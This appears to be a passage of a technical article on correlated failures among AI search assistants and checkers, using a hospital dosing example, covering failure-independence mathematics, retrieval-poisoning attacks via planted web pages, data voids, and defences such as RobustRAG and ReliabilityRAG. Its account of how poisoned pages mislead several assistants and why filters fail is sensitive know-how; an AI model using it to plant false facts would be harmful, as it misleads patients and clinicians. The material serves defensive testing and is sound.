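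Uncertainties in this kind of modelling can also lead analysts to overestimate common-cause risk and so distort decisions based on their estimates, according to a report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. For example, a hospital that assumed β = 1 would conclude that its second assistant was worthless and might remove it, even if it was catching most of the first one's errors.

| What the analyst knows | Method |
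|---|---|
| The shared source, and how each system behaves when it fails | A separate event in the fault tree |
| No list of shared sources, but both systems' answers to the same questions | A beta factor estimated from those answers |
| Some of the shared sources, and both systems' answers | Separate events for the known sources, and a beta factor for the remaining failures |
| Neither | A range of beta factors, with 1 as the worst case |

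An analyst who combines the methods has to avoid counting the same failures twice. Suppose three of the four joint failures in the test came from a page that already has its own event. With those three removed, the beta factor for everything else is 2/(26 + 2), or 0.07.

### Why some questions defeat everyone

Two assistants can also fail together without sharing any source, because some questions are harder than others. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee worked out how much this matters in software safety, where engineers hoped that several programs written by separate teams would rarely fail on the same input.

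For each question x, let θ(x) be its difficulty, defined as the chance that an assistant picked at random from some large population gets the question wrong. Averaging the difficulty over all questions gives the ordinary error rate, p:

p = E[θ].

Now pick two assistants at random, with no contact between them. On a given question, each is wrong with probability θ(x), so both are wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all questions, the chance that both are wrong is

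P(both wrong) = E[θ²].

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p². Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both wrong) = p² + Var(θ).

The first term is the chance that both systems fail if their failures are independent, and the second is never negative. The second term is zero only if every question is equally difficult, which is rare. The multiplication rule therefore nearly always underestimates the chance that two systems drawn from the same population fail together, even if their developers never share a document.

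Suppose two assistants always answer the same 90% of medicine questions correctly, and each has an independent 10% chance of error on the rest. Each is then wrong on 1% of questions overall. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 0.01% of them. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is ten times higher. The difference, 0.09%, equals the variance in the chance of error across questions.

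A poisoned page fits the same formula, because it makes a question difficult for every assistant that can find it. In the hospital example, the difficulty is 0.6 on 1% of questions and 0.01 on the rest. The variance of the difficulty is about 0.0034, and adding p² gives 0.0037, the same 0.37% as before. An analyst therefore cannot use the formula to tell a shared page from a question that is hard for some other reason. The formula also covers only two systems. For three or more, the analyst needs to know how difficulty is distributed across the questions, because the variance is not enough.

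At one extreme, every question is either always answered correctly or always answered wrongly, so the second assistant catches none of the first one's errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied a similar distinction for several classifiers trained on one set of data. Retraining can correct an error that depends on chance during training, but the retrained classifiers will probably all repeat an error caused by something missing from the data. The same should be true of asking an assistant the same question three times. Repeating the question may help if the assistant finds the false page on only some of its searches, but it won't help if the index contains no other page on the subject.

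#### Systems with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller extended the result to systems that find different questions difficult. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that two such systems fail on question x, then

P(both fail) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive when the two systems tend to fail on the same questions and negative when each does well where the other does badly. Suppose one system is wrong on 2% of questions about new medicines and never on old ones, while the other has the opposite pattern. If half the questions are about new medicines, each system is wrong 1% of the time, but they are never wrong together. So two systems can, in principle, fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent.

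*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses this formula for AI models that check software written by other AI models. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected under independence. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means the checker tends to miss the errors the first system makes. In the hospital example, the ratio for one assistant and the checker is 3.4, because the checker misses 36% of that assistant's errors but would miss only 10.7% if the errors were spread evenly over all questions. The ratio for both assistants and the checker is 107.

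Ghanem also explains why a contract with a separate supplier is weak evidence of independence. IEEE 1012, a leading standard for verifying software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Two companies could meet all three conditions while licensing the same model or sending their searches to the same index. Ghanem concludes that people should measure independence for each pair of systems instead of inferring it from who owns them. He acknowledges that his wider claim, that AI systems which write, defend and attack software will fail together, is still a hypothesis.

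### Experiments with independently written programs

The best-known test of independence is an experiment by Knight and Leveson in 1986. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at one university had no contact with those at the other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of those joint failures to a few mistakes, mainly in geometry.

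Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of those 48 failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

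Most of the failures came from one mistake. Part of the specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents, although none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

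Ron and colleagues then tested voting by taking the majority answer in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They conclude that voting is useful even when the programs are not independent.

Their published totals also suggest which failures voting removed. The number of groups that never failed is exactly what we would see if 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on another 10. This reconstruction is not in their paper, but it also reproduces the average of 131 failures per group. If it is correct, the 419 shared failures contributed an average of 157 failures per program before voting and 131 per group afterwards, because a group gives the wrong answer on those inputs whenever it contains at least two of the 18 programs,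 as 31% of groups do. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from removing failures that the programs did not share, most of them from one very unreliable program.

A hospital that takes a majority vote among AI assistants should expect the vote to remove most errors that only one assistant makes, but far fewer of those that come from a page they all read.

Two other studies from 2026 used more programming problems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 problems from twelve models. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the benefit it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five gave 44%. The figure was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results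 from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent failures would have raised it to about 0.95. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) applied Eckhardt and Lee's method to three problems, using old programs written by people and new ones generated by 14 models. They measured improvement by dividing the average failure rate of a single program by that of a pair, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. Pairing improved reliability, but how much depended on the problem, the programming language and the settings used to generate the code. By the same measure, pairing the two assistants in the hospital example reduces the failure rate by a factor of 4.3 (1.59% ÷ 0.37%), compared with 63 if they failed independently.

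Almeida and colleagues also cite a later experiment in which better training, stable specifications and a cleaner development process greatly reduced the number of joint failures. The correlation between programs therefore depends on how they are developed, and analysts cannot simply copy it from one project to another.

None of these programs searched the web, so a poisoned page or shared index can't explain their joint failures. The experiments support Eckhardt and Lee's argument better than they support any particular number in an assistant's fault tree. Two assistants with separate search services would probably still share some errors, and a common index would add more.

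### An estimate from ten invented topics

In their replication, Liu and colleagues planted posts about ten invented topics. The numbers of platforms that repeated an invented detail, out of ten for each topic, were 0, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8. These counts allow a rough estimate of correlation for real search assistants. The estimate below does not appear in their paper.

The average is 4.5, so a platform repeated a detail for 45% of the topics. If the ten platforms were independent and equally likely to repeat a detail, the number doing so would vary from topic to topic with a variance of

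10 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 2.475.

The actual sample variance is 5.17, about twice as large. Correlation increases the variance because the platforms then tend to repeat the same topics and avoid the same topics, which produces more very high and very low counts. If every pair of platforms has the same correlation ρ, the variance for N platforms is

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Setting this equal to 5.17, with N = 10 and p = 0.45, gives

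ρ = (5.17 / 2.475 − 1) / 9 ≈ 0.12.

A correlation of 0 would mean independence, and 1 would mean that the platforms always repeated exactly the same topics.

The estimated correlation of 0.12 is unreliable because it is based on only ten topics. Independent platforms would produce a spread this wide about 3% of the time, and a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0 to 0.66. Most of the result also comes from one topic, the misread storage box. Without it, the average rises to 5, the variance falls to 3, and the estimated correlation falls to 0.02.

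The platforms also differed in how likely they were to repeat a detail. DeepSeek cited none of the posts. If it also repeated none of their details, the other nine platforms each repeated details for half the topics on average, and the correlation among those nine is 0.16. Ignoring differences between platforms therefore makes the estimate too low.

The estimate also combines the effect of shared sources with the effect of topic difficulty. Liu and colleagues put one post about each topic on each of three websites, Sohu, YouTube and CSDN. Platforms may have repeated the same topics because they used the same index, because they read the same three posts separately, or because some topics were easier to find with any search service. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to use the same topics to compare platforms known to share an index with platforms known not to. The published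 counts do not show which platforms repeated each topic.

For comparison, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured correlations between errors when small language models answered questions without search. The correlation was about 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. They used a set of questions based on common misconceptions, which they acknowledge may have raised the figures. They also turn a correlation into a number of "effective" independent forecasters:

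N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.70, the average answer from ten copies of one model contains about as much information as the average from 1.4 independent forecasters. For ten platforms at a correlation of 0.12, the equivalent would be about 4.8 forecasters. These figures should not be used as the number of independent checks in a fault tree.

A correlation of 0.12 may sound harmless, but its effect depends on how often the systems fail. For two systems with the same failure rate p,

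P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

| Failure rate of each system | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, correlation 0.12 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20.3% | 23.2% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 13 |

In the planting experiment, where platforms often failed, the correlation adds little to the joint failure rate. If two assistants were each wrong 1% of the time, the same correlation would make joint errors 13 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays the same at lower failure rates, so the last two rows only illustrate the formula. They do show why correlations that look small matter in systems that need to be very reliable.

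### When an attacker chooses the moment

All these calculations use frequencies, and a security specialist might object that past frequencies are of little use when someone is trying to cause the failure. Unlike a failing pump, an attacker can choose the worst moment. The attacker can pick a medicine with few reliable pages and publish a poisoned page on the day a regulator withdraws the medicine. Last year's count of poisoned pages may therefore be a poor predictor of next year's.

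This is a good objection to using a single attack rate, but it does not affect the rest of the calculation. The chance that all three systems fail once a poisoned page exists is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 28.8%, however rare or common such pages are. The hospital can measure that figure without predicting anyone's behaviour. It can then calculate the overall risk for a range of attack rates:

| Share of questions with a poisoned page | All three fail, if overall rates are multiplied | All three fail, correct calculation | Ratio |
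|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0010% | 0.0039% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.0011% | 0.030% | 26 |
| 1% | 0.0027% | 0.29% | 107 |
| 10% | 0.081% | 2.9% | 36 |

The ratio of 107 therefore depends on the assumption that 1% of questions have a poisoned page. Multiplying the results of other risk assessments by 107 would not correct them.

Working backwards from a tolerable failure rate is often more useful than guessing the attack rate. Suppose the hospital will tolerate a wrong dose getting past all three systems on 1 question in 10,000. Ordinary errors account for a tenth of that, which leaves 0.00009 for poisoned pages. Dividing by 0.288, the chance that a poisoned page gets a wrong dose past all three systems, gives about 1 question in 3,200. The hospital then has to judge whether poisoned pages affect fewer than 1 in 3,200 of its questions. It may not know, but that rate is easier to discuss than a joint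 failure rate of 0.01%.

One range for all questions may also be too coarse. Attackers are likely to target subjects where a false answer is profitable or harmful and reliable pages are scarce. The hospital could use one range for common medicines and a higher one for rare or newly withdrawn ones, and report the results separately so an overall average doesn't hide the higher risk.

The 28.8% also assumes that an attacker publishes only one page. Anyone can question a public assistant, so an attacker can see which pages work and replace the ones that don't. If each new page had an independent 28.8% chance of misleading all three systems, the chance of at least one success in ten pages would be 1 − 0.712¹⁰, or about 97%. Pages on the same subject would probably succeed or fail together to some extent, which would lower that figure, but an attacker who learned from each failure could raise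 it. For a determined attacker, the analyst should use a range for this probability too, with an upper end close to 1.

Experiments with planted pages give some idea of how often an attacker who does not adapt would succeed. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, at least 7 of the 56 planted pages (12.5%) were cited by all three assistants at least once. Some of the answers citing these pages included warnings, and the assistants had three chances to cite each page, so the figure is not the chance that all three repeat a falsehood in response to one question. An organisation can still use it as a starting point until it has tested its own combination of assistants and checker.

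Accidental errors and deliberate attacks need separate events in the calculation. A misprint on a reference page or an editor's mistake on Wikipedia does not depend on an attacker's plans, so past frequencies are a reasonable guide to how often such errors will occur. If the analyst combined the two in one event, a long record of harmless misprints could make an attack look less likely than it is.

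## Reducing the dependence and testing the result

Each defence against shared false pages or outages works on a particular kind of failure, and most defences against false pages stop working in a data void. Published success rates are little help in choosing between defences because, as Xu and colleagues warn, the studies gave attackers different powers and budgets, so their results can't be ranked. They also found that few defences had been tested against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. A hospital therefore has to use its own systems to test any defence it buys.

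### A second index for the checker

If an assistant searches Bing and its checker searches Brave, a false page that only Bing returns can mislead the assistant but not the checker. The second service adds little direct cost, since the cheaper services in Unique's tests cost about $5 per 1,000 questions.

The larger drawback is disagreement between assistants. Suppose two assistants answer 1,000 questions, and for each question a web page gives a false answer. Each assistant's search index returns that page for 10% of the questions, and an assistant that receives the page always repeats the false answer.

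| | Both wrong | Only one wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same index, identical results | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Separate indexes, independent results | 10 | 180 | 190 |

The assistants give 200 wrong answers in either case, but the second index spreads them over more questions. This follows from

P(at least one wrong) = P(A wrong) + P(B wrong) − P(both wrong).

If each assistant's error rate stays the same, every joint failure that the second index removes adds one question on which at least one assistant is wrong.

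This is a good trade-off for a pharmacist who compares the two answers. Ninety fewer wrong doses get through, but the pharmacist has 180 disagreements to look up. If two wards each use a different assistant and never compare the answers, however, the number of questions on which at least one ward gets a wrong dose nearly doubles. A second index therefore helps mainly where a person or program compares the answers and stops when they differ.

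The benefit of separate indexes nearly disappears in a data void. If each index returns the false page 95% of the time, both assistants repeat it on about 90% of the questions even though their searches are independent. The benefit also disappears if failover moves the assistant onto the checker's index. The software should then mark the check as not independent, or suspend it.

### Approved sites

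A list of approved sites keeps out pages that an attacker puts on a new or obscure website. It would have blocked every page that Guerra and colleagues put on their new sites, but perhaps not those they put on an established one. Ordinary users can also publish on most of the sites cited most often by the platforms that Liu and colleagues studied. Approving a publisher, or one section of a site, is therefore safer than approving a whole domain.

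Approval also needs an expiry date, because a web address can change owners. Qazi and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues as evidence that an attacker could poison widely used data collections for under $60, partly by exploiting expired domains.

Limiting searches to a list of approved sites reduces coverage, since those sites may not give the dose for a rare condition. Less obviously, it also creates shared sources. If the assistant and the checker both read the same three sites, an error or outage at one of them is much more likely to affect both than when they searched the whole web. Giving them different lists helps. The assistant could use the hospital's prescribing manual and the checker could use the regulator's product information, though both documents may still take their figures from the manufacturer.

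### Counting origins instead of pages

A system that weighs sources should count separate origins rather than pages, because copies of one false page can outweigh a correct one. This addresses circular sourcing and mass posting. However, someone has to trace the pages to their origins, which is harder when a model has paraphrased a claim so thoroughly that no shared wording remains.

Two automatic filters for planted pages make opposite assumptions about what those pages look like. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes duplicates, groups the remaining documents by meaning and discards groups that look coordinated. *RAGSentinel* (2026) discards the documents that look least like the rest when a separate language model processes them.

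Suppose a search returns one planted page and six differently worded summaries of the regulator's leaflet. A filter that removes outliers would probably discard the planted page, while one that removes groups of similar pages might discard the six summaries. If the attacker had planted six pages against one genuine summary, the outlier filter would be more likely than the group filter to discard the genuine summary. *GuardRAG* acknowledges that a few planted documents may form no visible group and that honest documents which agree can look coordinated. Schlichtkrull notes that misleading documents from different sources also tend to resemble one another, so similarity alone can't show which documents to trust.

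Reducing each group to one vote is safer than deleting it. The six summaries would then count as one origin for the correct dose, and the pharmacist could still read them.

### Answering from each passage separately

An assistant normally puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single false passage can override the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a method called RobustRAG that keeps the passages apart. Its simpler version has four steps:

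1. The system gives the model one passage at a time, with the question, and tells it to reply "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant.
2. It extracts the keywords from each reply and counts how many replies contain each one. A passage that repeats "40 mg" fifty times still adds only one to the count.
3. It drops keywords whose count is below a threshold.
4. It asks the model to answer the question from the surviving keywords alone, without the passages.

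A second version combines the replies while the model is writing. At each step, the model uses each passage separately to estimate how likely each possible next word is. The system adds up these estimates and picks the word with the highest total. Each passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, so a single false passage has limited influence.

#### The guarantee

The guarantee covers an attacker who can insert up to a fixed number of passages, with any wording and anywhere in the results, and who knows exactly how the defence works. For a given question, it gives the worst answer such an attacker could cause.

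For multiple-choice questions, the method reduces to a vote, which shows why this is possible. Suppose a search returns ten passages and the attacker controls up to two of them. Of the eight honest passages, five support 20 mg, one supports 25 mg and two don't mention the dose. The correct answer, 20 mg, leads by four votes. The attacker can add only two votes to the runner-up, so 20 mg wins whatever the false passages contain. If only two honest passages supported 20 mg and none supported anything else, the lead would be two, the attacker could force a tie, and the guarantee would not apply.

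Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from each of several collections, using the top ten passages from Google Search and letting the attacker control one of them. With the Mistral 7B model, they could guarantee a correct answer to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news. When the model had to write short answers without options, the figure fell to 38%.

The guarantee describes the worst case, and the method did better against an actual attack. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on the short-answer news questions, an undefended system gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time, while the keyword version did so 15% of the time and answered 72% of the questions correctly.

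With no attack, accuracy on those questions was about the same with the defence (71%) as without it (69%). But answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long with the defence, and the keyword version's score for writing short biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, because keywords lose much of the information a longer text needs. The models tested were small and have long since been replaced, but the voting argument doesn't depend on the model.

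Nobody can calculate the guarantee for a live question, because the calculation requires a known correct answer and passages known to be honest. It can only show how often the defence would hold on a test set. A supplier that advertises "certified" answers should be able to state which test set it used and how many false passages it assumed.

#### Why the guarantee fails in a data void

Xiang and colleagues state that the problem is solvable only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, the guaranteed accuracy was zero.

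In a data void, the attacker may need only one passage. The threshold for keeping a keyword is

threshold = min(0.2 × n, 3),

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer instead of "I don't know". The threshold falls when n is small because the system would otherwise discard every keyword. Suppose the pharmacist's search returns ten passages about the medicine, but only the planted one gives a dose for kidney patients. Nine replies are "I don't know", so n is 1 and the threshold is 0.2. "40 mg" has a count of 1, passes easily, and becomes the answer.

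Later methods have the same limit. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately. A second program then checks the answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. With a perfect contradiction detector, the method removes any minority of documents that give false answers. With an imperfect detector, the paper's proof covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the documents.

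The method performed well within that limit. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o mini on recent news questions. When they put hidden instructions in the top-ranked of ten documents, accuracy fell from 76% to 70% with their method, from 71% to 68% with the keyword version of RobustRAG, and from 77% to 49% with no defence. They report a similar pattern for false facts.

But this system also discards documents that produce "I don't know". In the kidney example, this leaves only the planted page, with nothing to contradict it. Shen and colleagues say that a robust and accurate defence is "fundamentally impossible" unless the attacker controls only a small part of the results. *RAGSentinel* also offers a guarantee, again assuming that most documents are genuine.

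The two papers share three authors but make different assumptions about search rankings. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, because search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate the ranking. Trusting rank seems reasonable on a well-covered subject, but in a data void a planted page can rank first because it has no competitors, so giving extra weight to rank would help the attacker.

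### Declining when evidence is thin

The missing protection is a minimum amount of evidence. A hospital could require at least two independent sources for a dose, one of them on its approved list, and have the assistant decline to answer when it finds fewer. In the kidney example, the pharmacist would learn that the assistant had found only one source and would look up the dose elsewhere.

Suppose that for 40 of every 1,000 questions, the answer has only one origin, which is right in 37 cases and wrong in 3. If the assistant declines all 40, it prevents three wrong doses and withholds 37 correct ones. If looking up each declined question takes five minutes, the rule adds 200 minutes of work, or a little over an hour per wrong dose prevented. Most hospitals would probably accept that, but the same rule would make an assistant for casual questions tiresome to use.

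A system that declined every question would never repeat a false dose, so a low attack success rate proves little by itself. *PRA-RAG* (2026), another method for combining passages, therefore sets a minimum accuracy and looks for the lowest attack success rate possible without falling below it. A buyer should ask for both the accuracy and the attack success rate.

The two-origin rule fails if an attacker can make one origin look like two, so it also needs the approved list. An attacker can also use the rule to block answers by planting pages that contradict a correct dose. The assistant may not accept the false dose, but it could decline a question it used to answer. A sudden rise in refusals on one subject therefore deserves investigation.

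### Stored copies and a fallback that tells the user

A hospital can keep its own copies of the documents that matter most, such as the regulator's product information for every medicine it stocks. The copies remain available if the search service fails, its supplier withdraws it, or the regulator blocks crawlers. They also fill some data voids, because the assistant can always retrieve a document that gives the correct dose.

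The hospital must maintain its stored copies and may need a licence for them. If it replaces them every 30 days, a changed dose takes 15 days on average to reach the assistant, so safety notices need a faster route. An error in a stored copy also persists until the copy is replaced, and it becomes a new common cause of failure if the assistant and checker both use that copy. Each document needs a visible date and a date after which the software stops using it.

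The assistant needs a safe fallback for questions that the stored copies don't cover. The tests by Unique suggest that instructing the model is not enough. The surrounding software should detect the failure and either block the answer or add a notice that search was unavailable.

Detection can fail when the search service returns an empty page instead of an error message. To catch this, the software can send a query with a known result every minute and treat search as down if the expected page doesn't come back. This test won't catch a fault that affects only some queries. Users may also start to ignore the notices if they appear too often.

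### Shared sources and similar models

Even if a hospital changed every search service it uses, its assistants could still be wrong on the same questions, because the models themselves make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice exam questions by counting how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

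| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did models on the Hugging Face leaderboard that shared the same basic design. But more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two, so a buyer can't rely on company names to choose independent models.

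These figures come from multiple-choice exam questions, so a shared search index is unlikely to explain them. They measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Such agreement is the dangerous case for someone comparing two answers, because it looks like confirmation.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) studied forecasts instead. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the model's estimate minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

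The models probably could not search. The prompt contained the question, its background and a request for a single number, and Spiro describes no search step, although the paper never states that search was off. The results also suggest they could not search. The models made their forecasts after the events, so a search would often have found the outcome, yet they did much worse than the people who had forecast on Metaculus beforehand.

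Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one forecaster with some noise added. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the same outcome is part of both errors. If one forecaster always says 50% and another always says 60%, their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they know. Two forecasters who guess at random can also have highly correlated errors. If half the questions resolve as yes and each forecaster's guesses have a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation is

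0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8,

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.0625 is the variance of each forecaster's guesses. Such correlations do show that averaging the models' forecasts removes little of the error. But they don't show that the models share particular mistakes, and they should not go into a fault tree.

A better measure subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer ten sets of test questions, five times each and without tools. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and found the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then calculated

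κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share).

The expected share depends on how often each model is wrong and how often two wrong answers from other models match on the same question. Suppose two assistants are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.01 / 0.19, or 5.3%, of the cases where at least one was. If wrong answers match half the time, the expected share is half of that, or 2.6%. An observed share of 20% then gives a κ of about 0.18, where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

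Tieman and Markou also tried to predict this agreement from how similar two models' writing is. They measured similarity by compressing samples from both models together, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller. The average κ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing a reviewer with a different style may therefore reduce shared errors somewhat, but even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

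### A test that crosses models and indexes

A hospital can test whether its assistants fail together because they share a model or because they share an index. It builds four versions of an assistant, one for each combination of two models and two indexes. It asks all four the same questions, with known answers, and counts the questions that both members of a pair get wrong. For the pair with the same model and index, it runs one version twice. The counts below are invented and are given per 1,000 questions.

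| | Same index | Different indexes |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 12 | 7 |
| Different models | 8 | 2 |

Changing only the index removes five joint failures, and changing only the model removes four. Changing both removes ten, so in this example the hospital should do both. If the top row had been 12 and 11, a second index would have removed only one joint failure between two copies of the same model, and the money would have been better spent on a different model.

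A thousand questions are too few to reliably detect a difference of this size. Suppose only the first pair fails on seven questions and only the second pair fails on two, which accounts for the drop from 12 to 7. If there were no real difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. With 5,000 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 35 to 10, which would very rarely happen by chance.

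Several details can spoil the comparison:

- Different models write different search queries, so two versions with the same index may receive different pages. The hospital should also save one set of results and give it to both models. Any difference that remains then comes from how the models treat the documents.
- The versions may share a page fetcher or cache. Logs should show who downloaded each page and when.
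- Automatic failover can move a version to the wrong index during the test, so it should be off.
- A run with search off shows how many joint errors the models make from memory alone.
- If the hospital calculates κ, the other models that supply the chance figure should not use the index under test. Otherwise, the errors that index causes will count as ordinary chance agreement.

The results should include the questions that at least one version got wrong and those that a version declined to answer. Otherwise, a change that only replaced joint errors with refusals would look like a pure gain.

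### Acceptance tests

The crossed test helps a buyer choose a design. An acceptance test then checks whether the finished system is good enough to use. The hospital should set the pass marks before the test so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

| Test | Method | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Publish a harmless made-up fact on a site the hospital owns, then ask about it | The system declines or says that it found only one source |
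| False dose | Insert a false document into saved search results on a private test system | The checker does not approve the dose |
| Search off | Return an error, then a long delay, then an empty list | No answer appears without a notice that search failed |
| Failover | Block only the assistant's search service | The log names the new service, and the check no longer counts as independent if both use one index |
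| Ordinary questions | Ask questions with known answers | Accuracy stays above the agreed minimum |

A good invented fact might be the length of a bench in an imaginary garden. Publishing it on the web tests the whole route from the web to the answer, but assistants may be more careful with medicines than with benches. The private test covers the dangerous subject without putting a false dose on the web. It can't show whether a real search would have found the page, so the hospital needs both tests. The last row is needed because a system that always declined to answer would pass all the others.

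#### How many trials

Suppose the hospital runs 3,000 trials and sees no joint failures. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of that result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The result therefore supports a failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, observing no failures in n trials supports a rate below about 3/n at that confidence level. If one failure is allowed, more trials are needed to support the same rate.

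| Rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

If one joint failure occurs in 3,000 trials, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%. Running extra trials only after a failure, until the total looks acceptable, would make the stated confidence too high.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the hospital plants 30 pages and asks about each one 100 times, it has 3,000 answers but perhaps little more than 30 independent trials, because an assistant that ignores a page once will often ignore it again. Thirty trials without a failure can only support an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate. The hospital would do better to use many different facts and ask about each a few times.

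The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test. If none of the 3,000 ordinary questions involved a false page, the test doesn't show how the system handles one. Planting false pages tests this directly and takes far fewer trials. If 29 different false pages cause no joint failures, the chance of a joint failure when such a page exists is below about 10%. If the hospital also judges that false pages affect at most 1 in 1,000 of its questions, they should cause joint failures on fewer than 1 in 10,000. Establishing that limit with ordinary questions would take about 30,000 trials. The 1 in 1,000 figure remains a judgement, however, because tests with planted pages can't measure how often false pages affect real questions.

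A passing result also goes out of date, so the hospital should repeat the shorter tests when a supplier changes the model, index or fetcher. It should also repeat them on a fixed schedule, in case a supplier changes one of these without announcing it.

### Planting test pages responsibly

A test page on the open web can reach people outside the test, and its author can't fully withdraw it. After Liu and colleagues deleted the articles they had planted, for example, Doubao kept citing them. A test page could also end up in a future model's training data.

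The first safeguard is to publish as few false pages as possible. Testers can use saved search results to answer most questions about how a model or checker treats false documents, so public pages are justified only for finding out whether a search service will pick them up. Test pages should be on a site the tester owns, because adding a false fact to Wikipedia or someone else's forum would make their readers and volunteers test subjects without their consent.

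The fact should be harmless even to someone who believes it. That rules out facts about medicines, money, elections or real people, as well as imitating a real organisation. The subject should have an invented name that nobody is likely to search for by accident.

A notice saying that the page is a test protects readers, but it may also lead the assistant to add a warning that it would not add for an ordinary false page, so the system could pass too easily. One compromise is to put the notice on the site's home page and leave it off the test page. An assistant may then repeat the page's claim without the notice, so this is acceptable only if the claim is harmless by itself.

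When the test ends, the tester should replace the page with a statement that the fact was invented, and leave that statement up for several months. Deleting the page immediately would leave nothing to correct the copies in search indexes and caches. The tester should keep a record of every page and its dates, and later ask the assistants about the fact again to see whether they still repeat it.
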